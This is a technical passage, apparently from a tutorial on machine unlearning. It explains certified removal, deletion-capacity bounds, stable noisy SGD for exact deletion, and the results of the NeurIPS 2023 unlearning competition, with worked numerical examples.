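Retraining with the same b would give 1.003593. The gradient left at the new weight, 1.003590, is −0.0006. Retraining would have produced exactly this weight if b had been −1.0580 instead of −1.0586, and these two values are equally likely under the normal distribution to within 0.1%.

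For each deletion, the algorithm subtracts an upper bound on the leftover gradient from the budget. Guo and colleagues give two such bounds. The first holds for every dataset, and for logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 it is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), or 10 in this example. The second uses the actual step and data, and here it is ¼ × 999 × 0.00359² = 0.0032. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 0.228, so the first bound would not allow even one deletion, while the second allows about 70 like this one.

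Deleting a positive point moves the weight by only 0.0013 and uses about 0.0004 of the budget, so the developer could delete about 580 such points. Points that fit the model badly use more of the budget because they moved the weights further. Guo and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits, where oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest updates.

Their proof assumes a bound on the leftover gradient that does not depend on b. The worst-case bound meets this condition, but the second bound does not, because the algorithm computes it from the trained weights, which depend on b. The proof as stated therefore does not fully cover the version that makes the method practical.

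### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A developer who wants more deletions before retraining can increase the noise s, which enlarges the budget, or the regularisation λ, which makes each deletion move the weights less. Both changes reduce accuracy. In the example, the best-fitting weight is 1.046. Regularisation lowers it to 0.995, and the noise then moves it to 1.000. Noise of s = 1 has little effect here, but a budget 100 times as large needs s = 100, which would typically shift the weight by about 0.5.

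With many features, the noise reduces accuracy more. In some directions the data contain little information, so only the regularisation holds the weights in place. H is about λn in those directions, or 10 in the example, so even s = 1 moves the weights by about 0.1.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. For two of them, they used features from a network pretrained on public data. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they trained the feature network on the private data with differential privacy.

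| Dataset | Features | Time for one deletion | Time to retrain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (only the digits 3 and 8) | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s | 390 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | Public network | 0.48 s | 124 s | 258 |
| SST (film reviews) | Public network | 0.07 s | 61.5 s | 879 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Private network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours | 20,000 |

On LSUN, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions from a million images before it needed retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. That means it made nearly 50% more errors, though Guo and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small. Processing the 10,000 deletions one by one would take 80 minutes, whereas retraining once after collecting them all would take two minutes. The method therefore saves time on this dataset only if each deletion has to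 take effect promptly.

The SVHN speed-up is large because the baseline retrains the whole feature network. The developer does not update that network after a deletion, so the network's differential privacy has to cover the deleted points, and its ε is added to the linear model's. For ten deletions with a total ε of about 0.1, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy under the same conditions.

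The method is practical only for small models because it inverts the Hessian, which has d² entries for d weights and takes on the order of d³ operations to invert. For 1,000 weights that is a billion operations, which is quick. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian alone would fill 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The proof also requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. Guo and colleagues therefore apply the update only to a linear model on top of fixed features.

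Deleting points in a batch saves computation because the developer computes and inverts the Hessian only once. However, the worst-case bound on the leftover gradient grows with the square of the batch size, because the single Hessian becomes a worse approximation as the batch grows.

### When there are as many weights as points

The analysis by Guo and colleagues does not track how the noise affects predictions as the number of weights grows. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study models where the number of weights p is comparable to the number of points n. They add the noise to the weights after the update instead of to the loss, and require the guarantee to hold with δ = 0. To meet this requirement, they use Laplace noise with a random direction and a typical length of p·r/ε, where r is the largest distance between the updated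 and the retrained weights.

For one deletion, they prove that a single Newton step has an error r of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = p = 10,000, ε = 1 and all constants dropped, the consequences are as follows:

- r is about 0.01, so the noise vector has a length of about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.
- A feature vector in their setting has a length of about 1. The noise points in a random direction among 10,000, so it changes a prediction's weighted sum by about 100/√10,000 = 1.
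- The weighted sum itself is typically about 1, so the noise is as large as the signal.

Adding data does not reduce the noise's effect on predictions, which stays near 1 because p grows with n. A second Newton step does reduce it. Close to the solution, each step roughly squares the error, so r falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The noise then has a length of about 1 and changes a prediction by 0.01, and this effect keeps shrinking as n grows. In simulations with logistic regression, the error after two steps fell faster than the theorem requires.

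Deleting more points at once takes more steps. By the formula, a model trained on a million points needs two steps for one deletion, three for ten and five for fifty. The theorem does not cover batches that grow as fast as the cube root of the number of training points, which is 100 for a million points. It also assumes normally distributed features, a smooth convex loss and strongly convex regularisation. Its guarantee holds for most random datasets, but not all.

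Whether a second step is needed depends on the type of guarantee. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) uses normally distributed noise, which needs a length of only about √p·r/ε. In the example this is 1 instead of 100, so one step is enough. Normal noise cannot satisfy a guarantee with δ = 0, so the paper defines a different one. Telling the updated model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution has mean 0 or mean ε. With ε = 0.75, a test that wrongly flags a retrained model as updated 5% of the time can correctly flag an updated one at most about 19% of the time.

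Their simulations support this. As n and p rose together from 500 to 5,000, the prediction error of the one-step method stayed constant with Laplace noise and fell roughly as 1/√p with normal noise. Their theorem limits batches to about n^(1/4) points, or 32 when n is a million, which is a smaller limit than in Zou and colleagues' theorem.

### How many points a developer can delete

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) studies how many training points a developer can delete before the model becomes noticeably worse on new data. It defines deletion capacity as the largest number of deletions, m, that an algorithm can handle while meeting its (ε, δ) guarantee and keeping the excess risk below a small fixed level.

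Sekhari and colleagues analyse one Newton step followed by normally distributed noise. For n training points, d weights and m deletions, their bound on the excess risk is √d·m²/(ε·n²) + m/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a fixed ε, the first term stays small as long as m is below about n/d^(1/4). Differential privacy alone, with no update after a request, generally guarantees only about n/d^(1/2) deletions. With a million points and 10,000 weights, these limits are 100,000 and 10,000 deletions before constants. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined how many deletions algorithms that rely on differential privacy can handle, closing the gap between Sekhari and colleagues' upper and lower bounds.

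Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem in which no algorithm can delete more than a constant fraction of the data, even with access to all the remaining points.

The analysis assumes that the training points are independent draws from one distribution. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and neither the loss nor its Hessian may change too quickly. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) extends the approach to non-smooth regularisation terms, but requires a bounded Hessian.

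Zou and colleagues object that the constants in these assumptions are not constant when there are as many weights as data points. A single data point curves the loss in only one direction. In all other directions, the curvature comes from regularisation and is of order 1/n. With curvature this small, the bound on the Newton step's error grows with n instead of shrinking, so it is uninformative in that setting.

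### The best accuracy that any method can reach

Until 2026, it was unclear whether an approximate method could be more accurate than retraining. Retraining loses the deleted points' information, and a looser guarantee might allow a developer to keep some of it. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, prove that the lowest excess risk any method can guarantee is of order

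1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the error from learning from n points, and the second is the error added by deletion. For retraining, the second term is (m/n)², without the exponential factor. With d = 100 weights and ε = 1, that factor is 0.98, so retraining is essentially optimal. The factor becomes small only when ε is much larger than d, but even ε = 100 would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of e^100, which is no protection.

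The table compares methods for a million points, 10,000 deletions, 100 weights and ε = 1 with δ = 0. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Order of the excess risk | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0001 |
| Continued training from the old weights, plus noise | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0001 |
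| One Newton step plus noise | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0002 |
| Lowest possible | 1/n + (m/n)²e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.0001 |

The Newton entry comes from a sharper analysis of the algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues. The method is about as accurate as retraining until m exceeds roughly εn/d (10,000 in this example), after which the noise dominates the error.

To prove the lower bound, Regehr and colleagues construct a dataset for estimating an average in which a small fraction of the points, about m/(5n), lie at some location v and the rest are zeros. A deletion request can remove every point at v, which leaves only zeros whatever v was. To be more accurate than a retrained model, the updated model must still be shifted towards v. But the guarantee requires its distribution to be close to the same reference distribution for every possible v. The number of clearly different locations grows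 exponentially with d, so the reference distribution can give most of them only a tiny probability. The updated model can therefore be reliably shifted towards every possible v only if e^ε is about as large as the number of locations.

This is a worst case, in which the people who request deletion hold the informative points. If people withdraw at random, the remaining data still represent the population, and the excess risk of retraining is only of order 1/(n − m).

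Regehr and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the lowest possible risk. With high probability, it returns a point near the original model, which was trained on all the data. To satisfy the deletion guarantee, it must occasionally return such points when it runs on the remaining data alone, so it sometimes draws from a wide ball around the retrained model. The gain in accuracy comes from keeping information about the deleted data, which is possible only because the guarantee is so weak. The algorithm also computes the retrained weights, so it saves no time over retraining.

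The bounds assume a smooth, strongly convex loss whose gradient is zero at the best weights. The upper and lower bounds match for estimating an average. For other losses, they differ by the condition number, which is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Regehr and colleagues allow the algorithm to store all the data and use any amount of computation. They leave open the best achievable accuracy when storage or time is limited, or when the loss is not convex.

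### Deletion time compared with retraining time

Since no useful guarantee allows better accuracy than retraining, the reason to use an approximate method is to save time. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, compare the time of the best deletion algorithm with that of full retraining, each on the hardest problem of a given kind. They study strongly convex losses and assume that the deletion algorithm cannot access the deleted data. They find three regimes, which depend on the number of deleted points, the number of weights and the strictness of the guarantee:

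- Adding noise to the trained model is enough, and no further training is necessary.
- Deletion needs some training but much less than starting again.
- No method is substantially faster than retraining.

One method adds noise to the weights and then continues training. The noise must be large enough to hide how far the deleted points moved the weights. If few points are deleted, the noise is small and the developer may accept the loss of accuracy. If many points are deleted, or the guarantee is strict, the noise can push the weights as far from the solution as a random start would be, which makes the old model useless as a starting point.

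In the middle regime, the speedup depends on how much closer the old weights are to the new solution than a fresh start is. Suppose each pass through the data halves the distance to the solution. Training from a distance of 1 takes 20 passes to come within one millionth. If deleting 100 of a million points moved the solution by about 0.0001, training from the old weights would take 7 passes, which is about three times faster.

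Allouah and colleagues analyse an algorithm that continues training in this way and then adds noise. Its deletion capacity does not depend on the number of weights, d, and is of order n√α, where n is the number of data points and α is the excess risk the developer accepts. With a million points and α = 0.0001, this is on the order of 10,000 deletions. The Newton method of Sekhari and colleagues must compute a Hessian, which takes on the order of n·d² operations, about the same as d passes through the data.

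Regehr and colleagues found that the original proof wrongly assumed that the weights that minimise the training loss also minimise the expected loss on new data, which dropped a term that can be large. Their corrected proof shows that the algorithm matches the accuracy of retraining if the remaining training error and the noise are small enough, which supports the same order of capacity. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their own analysis.

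The limits found by Van Waerebeke and colleagues do not apply to methods that use the deleted data. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) develops a method that uses the gradients of the deleted points and still has a proven (ε, δ) bound.

### Methods that see only the deleted data

In October 2026, Radić and colleagues proved that when a developer no longer has the rest of the training data, deletion can be impossible however much computation they use. The theorem covers algorithms that receive only the trained model and the points to delete, with no other saved statistics.

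As in the threshold example in the first section, the proof looks for several datasets that lead to the same trained model but to very different models once the same points are gone. A support vector machine, a classifier that uses the smallest weights that separate the classes with a fixed margin, provides a simple case. It must find the shortest w for which w·x is at least 1 for every positive example:

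- One dataset has positive examples at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). The other has them at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1).
- Both give w = (10, 0), because (0.1, 0) determines the weights and the second example already satisfies its condition.
- Without (0.1, 0), retraining gives (5, 5) for the first dataset and (5, −5) for the second.

An algorithm given only w = (10, 0) and the deleted point has the same input in both cases, but the correct answers are 10 apart, so whatever it returns is at least 5 away from one of them. If the coordinates were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the answers would be 100 apart, and the gap has no upper limit. Noise of a fixed size cannot mask it, so no finite ε works for all datasets, even for a single deletion.

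More generally, if N datasets share a trained model but lead to clearly separated retrained models, ε must be at least about ln N. The updated model has a single distribution, which must stay close to those of all N retrained models, so it must divide its probability among them. Radić and colleagues measure closeness with Rényi divergence, and a suitable bound on it implies the (ε, δ) condition. They also require the algorithm to leave the model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Otherwise, an algorithm that always returned the same random model would pass.

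The theorem covers only guarantees that must hold for every dataset and every deletion request, so a method that uses only the deleted data can still work well on a particular model. A learner could also avoid the theorem's limit by storing enough of its data inside the model. The theorem doesn't apply to certified removal, because the Newton step in that method uses the Hessian, which the developer computes from the remaining data.

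## Gradient descent that retrains only for a chosen fraction of deletions

Certified removal changes the model after every deletion and uses noise to hide the small error this leaves. Noise can also help with exact deletion. If training is random enough, retraining without the deleted point could usually have produced the existing model equally well, so the developer can keep that model and retrain only in the remaining cases. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, by Ullah, Mai and colleagues, builds two versions of SGD on this idea. A parameter ρ (rho) sets the share of deletions that lead to retraining, and lowering it makes the model less accurate.

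### When the old model can stay

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A training algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing any single training point changes the distribution of trained models by at most ρ in total variation distance.

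In the first section's example, training gives model P in 70% of runs with the point and 40% without it, so the total variation distance is 0.3. The deletion rule given there changes the model in 30% of cases. This rule is a coupling, a way of linking two random results so that each keeps its own distribution. No coupling can make the results differ less often than the total variation distance. In the example, P must become 30 percentage points less likely, so the model must change in at least 30% of cases. For any two distributions, some coupling reaches this minimum.

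A method that retrains for only a share ρ of deletions therefore needs a ρ-TV-stable training algorithm. Conversely, any such algorithm allows this kind of deletion in principle. Quantized k-means is one example, and its stability comes from rounding. For SGD, the hard part is finding a coupling that takes little computation, because the developer trains the first model before anyone knows which point will be deleted, and checking whether that model can be kept must take far less work than retraining.

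### Training on a small random sample

The simpler version is ordinary SGD with few steps. Each of the T steps draws a fresh random batch of m of the n training points. A point is in each batch with probability m/n, so its chance of being in at least one batch is at most T·m/n. The developer sets T·m = ρn, which makes this chance at most ρ. With a million points and ρ = 0.01, the developer could run 100 steps with batches of 100.

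To delete a point, the developer looks it up in a saved list of the points that training used. If the point is not on the list, the model stays the same. If it is, the developer goes back to the first training step that used it and retrains from there on the remaining data.

The result is exact because a random batch of 100 that doesn't contain the deleted point is a random batch of 100 from the other 999,999 points. The batches the developer keeps therefore have the same distribution as batches drawn without the point, and the algorithm redraws the later ones.

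This is the replay method from the first section with much shorter training, so at most 10,000 of the million points enter a batch and the model learns nothing from the rest. A developer who trained on 10,000 points picked at random would get roughly the same accuracy and save the same amount of computation.

### Reusing noisy steps

The second version adds random noise to every gradient:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × (batch gradient + noise)

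The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The developer saves the batch, gradient, noise and parameters of every step. A deletion then goes as follows:

1. Find the first step whose batch contained the deleted point. Replace the point with a random remaining one and correct the batch gradient.
2. Compare how likely the saved noisy gradient is under the corrected gradient and under the old one. If it is at least as likely under the corrected gradient, keep it. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
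3. If the noisy gradient stays, the parameters after this step stay too. Go on to the next step that used the point.
4. If it does not stay, reflect it about the midpoint between the old and the corrected gradient, and retrain from the next step with fresh randomness.

Suppose that, in one coordinate, the old gradient is 0, the corrected gradient is 0.1 and σ is 1. A saved noisy gradient of 0.5 is more likely under the corrected gradient than under the old one, so it always stays. A saved value of −1 has a density ratio of e^(−0.105), so it stays with probability 0.90. Otherwise, the reflection changes it to 1.1.

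After this step, the noisy gradient has exactly the distribution that training with the corrected batch would give it. The values that stay follow the lower of the two bell curves at each point. The rest of the new curve, where it rises above the old one, lies entirely above the midpoint, 0.05, while the rejected values all lie below it. Because the two curves are mirror images about that midpoint, reflecting the rejected values across it fills in the rest of the new curve exactly. Overall, 4% of values move, which is the total variation distance between the curves.

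The checks take little computation. On average, a deleted point appears in T·m/n steps, and each of those steps needs two new gradients. With a million training points, that is about a millionth of the training work.

Adding noise lets training use more data for the same retraining fraction ρ. With a million points, 100 weights, ρ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the paper's settings give about 16 steps with batches of about 4,000, or about 63,000 gradients in total. About 6% of the points enter a batch, but only about 1% of deletions lead to retraining.

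The noise also makes the trained model differentially private, with ε = ρ√(ln(1/δ)), ignoring constants. For a total variation distance ρ of 0.01 and δ of one in a million, ε is about 0.04 by this formula. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) instead uses noisy SGD for approximate deletion, with a different measure of closeness.

### Why testing step by step wastes noise

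Testing each step separately rejects more models than necessary. Suppose a deletion shifts the gradient by 0.01σ at each of 100 steps. Each test has a 0.4% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is 33%. Yet the total variation distance between whole runs with and without the deleted data is only about 4%. In a test of the whole run, steps that favour the old data would offset steps that favour the new data, but the step-by-step test stops at the first failure.

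In general, the chance of retraining is about √T times larger than necessary. One could test the whole run at once and, after a failure, retrain until a run passes. In this example, 4% of deletions would then need about 25 retrainings each. That averages about one retraining per deletion, the same as retraining every time. Ullah and colleagues leave a faster whole-run method as an open problem.

They compensate by adding more noise and taking fewer steps. They need fewer steps because they use accelerated SGD, which carries part of each step into the next.

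### The price of a small ρ

For n points and d weights, Ullah and colleagues prove that the excess risk on the training data is at most

min{ 1/√(ρn), (√d/(ρn))^(4/5) }

up to constants, and that a deletion takes an expected ρ times the computation of training. The first term belongs to the random-sample version and the second to the noisy version. The proof assumes a smooth convex loss whose gradients have limited length. The constants depend on that limit, on the smoothness and on the size of the region that contains the solution.

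With all constants set to 1, a million points and a million weights, the bound on excess risk is 0.001 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.01 it rises to 0.01, with a hundredth of the retraining. For comparison, a model that ignores the data has an excess risk of at most 1. The noisy version has higher bounds, 0.004 at ρ = 1 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.01. With 100 weights, its bounds fall to 0.0001 and 0.004, below those of the version without noise. The noisy version has the lower bound whenever the number of weights, d, is below (ρn)^(3/4), which is 1,000 for ρ = 0.01.

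### Is this better than retraining every time?

Ullah and colleagues argue that their method is a strict improvement on retraining after every request, provided the target accuracy is modest. Training a model to an excess risk of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, gradients, and their own training takes no more. The baseline repeats this work for every request, while their method repeats it for one request in a hundred, or 100 gradients per deletion on average. If the target excess risk is below the bound for ρ = 1, their method saves nothing.

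They add that reducing the training error far below 1/√n usually gains little, because no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk on new data below about 1/√n for this class of problems. But 1/√n is 0.001 in the example, and reaching that training error with a million weights requires ρ = 1. The hundredfold saving raises the bound for new data from about 0.002 to 0.011. The argument works better for small models. With 100 weights, the noisy version reaches a training error of 0.001 while retraining for only about 6% of deletions.

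The method also reduces computation only on average. Any single deletion can force almost a full retraining, so a developer with a deadline for each request must keep enough computing power for the worst case. If requests can wait, the developer can handle a hundred of them together with one retraining. The method then saves nothing at ρ = 0.01, because a hundred requests lead to about one retraining on average.

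As with SISA, exactness requires that requests do not depend on the random choices made in training.

### How small can ρ be?

If ρ is much smaller than 1/n, replacing all n points one after another would hardly change the distribution of the model, so the model would depend very little on the data. Ullah and colleagues prove that the excess risk of any ρ-TV-stable algorithm is at least of order 1/(ρn) on some dataset. For a million points and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.0001. The upper bound guaranteed for the random-sample version in high dimensions is a hundred times larger.

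A second lower bound, of order 1/√(ρn), matches that version's rate when there are many weights. Its proof covers only algorithms whose output spreads smoothly over possible models. It does not cover the random-sample version, which can produce only a finite number of models, so a better algorithm may exist.

Both limits apply only to stable algorithms, which let the developer keep the model after most deletions. Least-squares regression changes its weights after every deletion, but the update takes so little computation that the algorithm doesn't need to be stable.

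### The experiment

Ullah and colleagues trained logistic regression on 60,000 MNIST images using noisy SGD without acceleration, for 200 steps with batches of 50. They then processed 300 random deletions and 300 insertions of new images, repeating this ten times for each noise level from σ = 0 to 1.1.

Without noise, a request forces retraining whenever its image was in one of the batches. The chance of this is about 15%, so about 90 of the 600 requests should force retraining. Retraining became rarer as the noise increased, and at small values such as σ = 0.1, accuracy fell only slightly compared with the drop in retraining. But 200 batches of 50 images are only a sixth of one pass through the data, so even a full retraining is quick. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mechanism works than that it saves much time in practice.

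### Fewer tests with a binary tree

Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, remove most of the waste from step-by-step testing. They use training algorithms that pass through the data once in random order and need only a running total. One is dual averaging:

new parameters = starting parameters − learning rate × (sum of all gradients so far)

The algorithm stores noisy sums over blocks of consecutive points, with block sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total after seven points, for example, is the sum of the stored values for points 1 to 4, points 5 and 6, and point 7. The blocks form a binary tree, and each point lies in only one block of each size, so with a million points each one lies in about 20 blocks.

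To delete a point, the developer moves the last point into its position. The order was random, so any point was equally likely to be there. The developer then runs the same accept-or-reflect test on the blocks that contain that position. This takes at most about 20 tests, however many steps training took.

For smooth losses, this lowers the bound on excess risk for new data to 1/√n + √d/(ρn), from 1/√n + (√d/(ρn))^(2/3) for the earlier noisy version. The table gives bounds for a million points and ρ = 0.01, omitting constants and logarithms.

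| Method | Paper | Bound on excess risk for new data | 100 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, smooth loss | Ullah and colleagues | 1/√n + 1/√(ρn) | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Binary tree, smooth loss | Ullah and Arora | 1/√n + √d/(ρn) | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Binary tree, non-smooth loss | Ullah and Arora | 1/√n + d^(1/4)/√(ρn) | 0.033 | 0.317 |
| Binary tree, smooth linear models | Ullah and Arora | 1/√n + 1/(ρn)^(2/3) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
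| Binary tree, non-smooth linear models | Ullah and Arora | 1/√n + 1/(ρn)^(1/3) | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The bounds in the rows for linear models do not depend on the number of weights, because the method first compresses the features with a random projection. These rows include logistic regression, for which Ullah and Arora support deletion without increasing the order of the risk. With ρ = n^(−1/4), both terms of the bound equal 0.001 for a million points, and a deletion takes about 32,000 gradients on average instead of a million.

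The omitted logarithms matter, though, because the proof bounds the chance of retraining by ρ times the height of the tree. With 20 levels and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 20% rather than 1%.

Ullah and Arora also treat new data differently from the 2021 method, which handles an insertion like a deletion, so adding a point can force retraining. They argue that this is unnecessary, because nobody who adds a point asks the developer to hide that it was once missing. Their alternative retrains only in proportion to the number of deletions, but its guarantee covers the model and not the metadata, so the developer has to keep the order of the points secret.

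### Models that learn from one user after another

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) extends the tree method to systems that learn by trial and error. In its example, a shop recommends products to one user after another and learns from each response. When a user withdraws, the algorithm replaces that user's interactions with a dummy record and tests the affected sums. For T users, the expected computation is ρ√(ln T) times that of a full retraining, or 3.7% of it for a million users and ρ = 0.01.

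The measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best recommendations. Regret normally grows with √T. Stability adds regret proportional to 1/ρ, which does not grow with the number of users except logarithmically, so the added regret per user shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

That term can still be very large. A system with 10 products that remembers the last two choices has 100 possible states. With five recommendations per user, ρ = 0.01 and constants dropped, the extra term is about 560 million. Regret cannot exceed 5 per user, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 100 million users. The paper's lower bound has a much smaller extra term, 500,000 in this example, so a better algorithm may be possible.

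### What carries over to neural networks

The tests require only that the training loss be a sum over data points, not that it be convex, so they also apply to neural networks. Any deletion that passes them is exact. *Descend or Rewind?* finds that for non-convex losses, a run with the deleted point and a run without it can diverge exponentially. This is not a problem here, because the developer keeps a run unchanged if it passes every test and discards the later steps if it fails one.

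The accuracy bound does not apply here, so developers have to measure accuracy. The share of deletions that need retraining also depends on the length of the gradients, which developers can limit by clipping any gradient above a set length. Without clipping, deleting a typical point may still pass the tests, but deleting an outlier with a very long gradient is likely to force retraining.

The greater obstacle is the length of training. With the random-sample version, training for ten epochs uses every point ten times, so every deletion forces retraining. With the noisy version, the chance of retraining is at most G·T/(σ·n), where G is the longest gradient allowed for one point. Keeping this chance at 1% in the example with 16 steps and 100 weights requires σ = 0.0016G, which gives a noise vector of length 0.016G. For a network trained for 10,000 steps on a million points, the same 1% chance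 requires σ = G. If that network has a million weights, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as the longest gradient, and training would learn very little. Saving the parameters of every step would also take 40 gigabytes, not counting the gradients and the noise.

Some later work applies the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. According to the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), the FATS method achieves exact deletion through total variation stability and needs fewer rounds of communication. However, training has to follow a schedule that keeps it stable.

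Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, address the problems of noise and storage together. Their devices change the model slightly along random directions, measure how the loss responds, and record one number per example and direction, without computing gradients. The algorithm adds noise to these numbers instead of to all the weights, so a batch of 32 examples with four directions each needs 128 noise values, whatever the size of the model. The directions come from a fixed pool, so the developer can store each step as a short list of coefficients, but the model can move only along those directions.

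The waste from step-by-step testing remains. At the recommended noise level, if every device takes part in each round, the bound on the chance of retraining is about 0.4·ρ√T at the end of training. For 1,000 steps and ρ = 0.01, that is 13%. In tests on conventional models and large language models, deletions took up to 56.1% less total time than retraining, making them at most 2.3 times as fast.

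## Approximate deletion from deep networks

The noise that makes training stable enough for exact deletion would make a large neural network far less accurate, and sharding lowers accuracy on hard tasks. In most work on deep networks, the developer therefore trains one model in the ordinary way. When a deletion request arrives, the developer briefly adjusts the trained weights until the points to delete, called the forget set, no longer seem to influence the model. This keeps accuracy high, needs no metadata and takes a small fraction of the time retraining would. But few of these methods have a proven bound on the influence that remains, so the developer has to test whether the deletion worked.

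### Three ways to change a trained network

The simplest method is to continue training the network on the retained data, meaning all training points outside the forget set. Networks tend to lose what they learned from data they are no longer trained on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. However, a network that already fits the retained data has small gradients on them, so further training does little to remove the forget set's influence from its weights.

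Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set directly. On its own it has no natural stopping point. A retrained model would have a moderate loss on the deleted points, but ascent can drive the loss up without limit, and it also damages predictions for similar points that should stay. Developers therefore usually combine it with further training by minimising

β × (average loss on the retained data) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set).

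NegGrad+ combines further training on the retained data with gradient ascent on the forget set, weighted by β. Setting β = 1 gives only further training, and β = 0 gives only ascent. A related method, SCRUB, keeps the new model's predictions close to the original model's on the retained data and pushes them away on the forget set.

Another approach is to add random noise to some of the network's weights, or reset them to random values, and then train on the retained data to restore accuracy. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use updates that each move the weights slightly towards fresh random values while applying gradient descent on the retained data and gradient ascent on the forget set.

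### The 2023 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference, compared many such methods on one task. The organisers' report, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams.

The organisers trained a network to guess which of ten age groups a person belonged to from a photograph of their face. It was right on 96.4% of test images. Some people then withdrew their photographs, about 2% of the training data. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the networks or the details of the scoring.

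Each entry had to process 512 copies of the network within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per copy. The organisers estimated that this was about a fifth of the retraining time, which implies that retraining took about five minutes. A network that retrains this quickly doesn't need approximate deletion, but the task was small because scoring an entry requires hundreds of retrained networks.

The definition of deletion requires comparing distributions, so the organisers retrained 512 networks without the forget set and ran each entry 512 times. Each network gives a probability for the correct age group of every deleted photograph. For each photograph, the 512 probabilities from the updated networks should have a similar distribution to the 512 from the retrained networks if the deletion succeeded.

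The scoring program measures the difference by searching for a rule that tells the two sets apart. Suppose 80% of the updated networks, but only 10% of the retrained ones, give a photograph's correct age group a probability above 0.9. The first share is 8 times the second, so ε in the (ε, δ) condition is at least ln 8, or about 2.1, ignoring the tiny δ. The program tries many thresholds and keeps the largest ε.

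It also tries pairs of thresholds. For example, the updated networks might all give a probability between 0.70 and 0.75, while the retrained ones range from 0.5 to 0.95 with the same median. A rule that flags everything between 0.70 and 0.75 separates these sets well, but no single threshold does.

A photograph earns the most points if its ε is below 0.5, and each further 0.5 halves the points. An ε of 2.1 therefore earns a sixteenth of the maximum. The average over all deleted photographs is the forgetting score, and

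final score = forgetting score × (accuracy on retained data ÷ a retrained network's) × (accuracy on test data ÷ a retrained network's).

An entry with 95% of a retrained network's accuracy on both sets would lose about 10% of its score.

### What the winning entries did

Most of the leading entries first erased and then repaired:

- Fanchuan pushed the predictions for the deleted photographs towards equal probabilities for all age groups. It then alternated between making the network's outputs for deleted and retained photographs less similar and training on the retained data.
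- Kookmin reset the 30% of the convolutional weights (those in the network's image filters) with the smallest gradients on a NegGrad+ loss. It then trained on the retained data, with the surviving convolutional weights learning at a tenth of the speed.
- Seif added random noise to the convolutional weights and trained on the retained data for four epochs.
- Sebastian reset the 99% of the weights that were smallest in size and then trained on the retained data.

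Sebastian, which resets 99% of the weights, had the highest forgetting score, but its score fell the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy. Resetting that many weights is close to training from scratch, so the result fits the general trade-off.

Several of the seven leading entries that Triantafillou and colleagues analysed beat five published methods, both before and after the adjustment for accuracy. The organisers tuned the published methods on the competition's score to make the comparison fairer, but the teams had spent weeks improving their entries against that score.

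The ranking also changed with the dataset. On a set of handwritten characters of about the same size, Sebastian did best without any new tuning, but none of the settings the organisers tried for Fanchuan worked well. Only some of the leading entries still beat the published methods. A method that deletes well on one dataset may therefore not do so on another.

The average score also hides differences between people. Some photographs had an ε near the measurable maximum under all 12 methods the organisers compared. The photographs that were hardest to forget differed between Sebastian and Forget, the two entries with the best forgetting scores.

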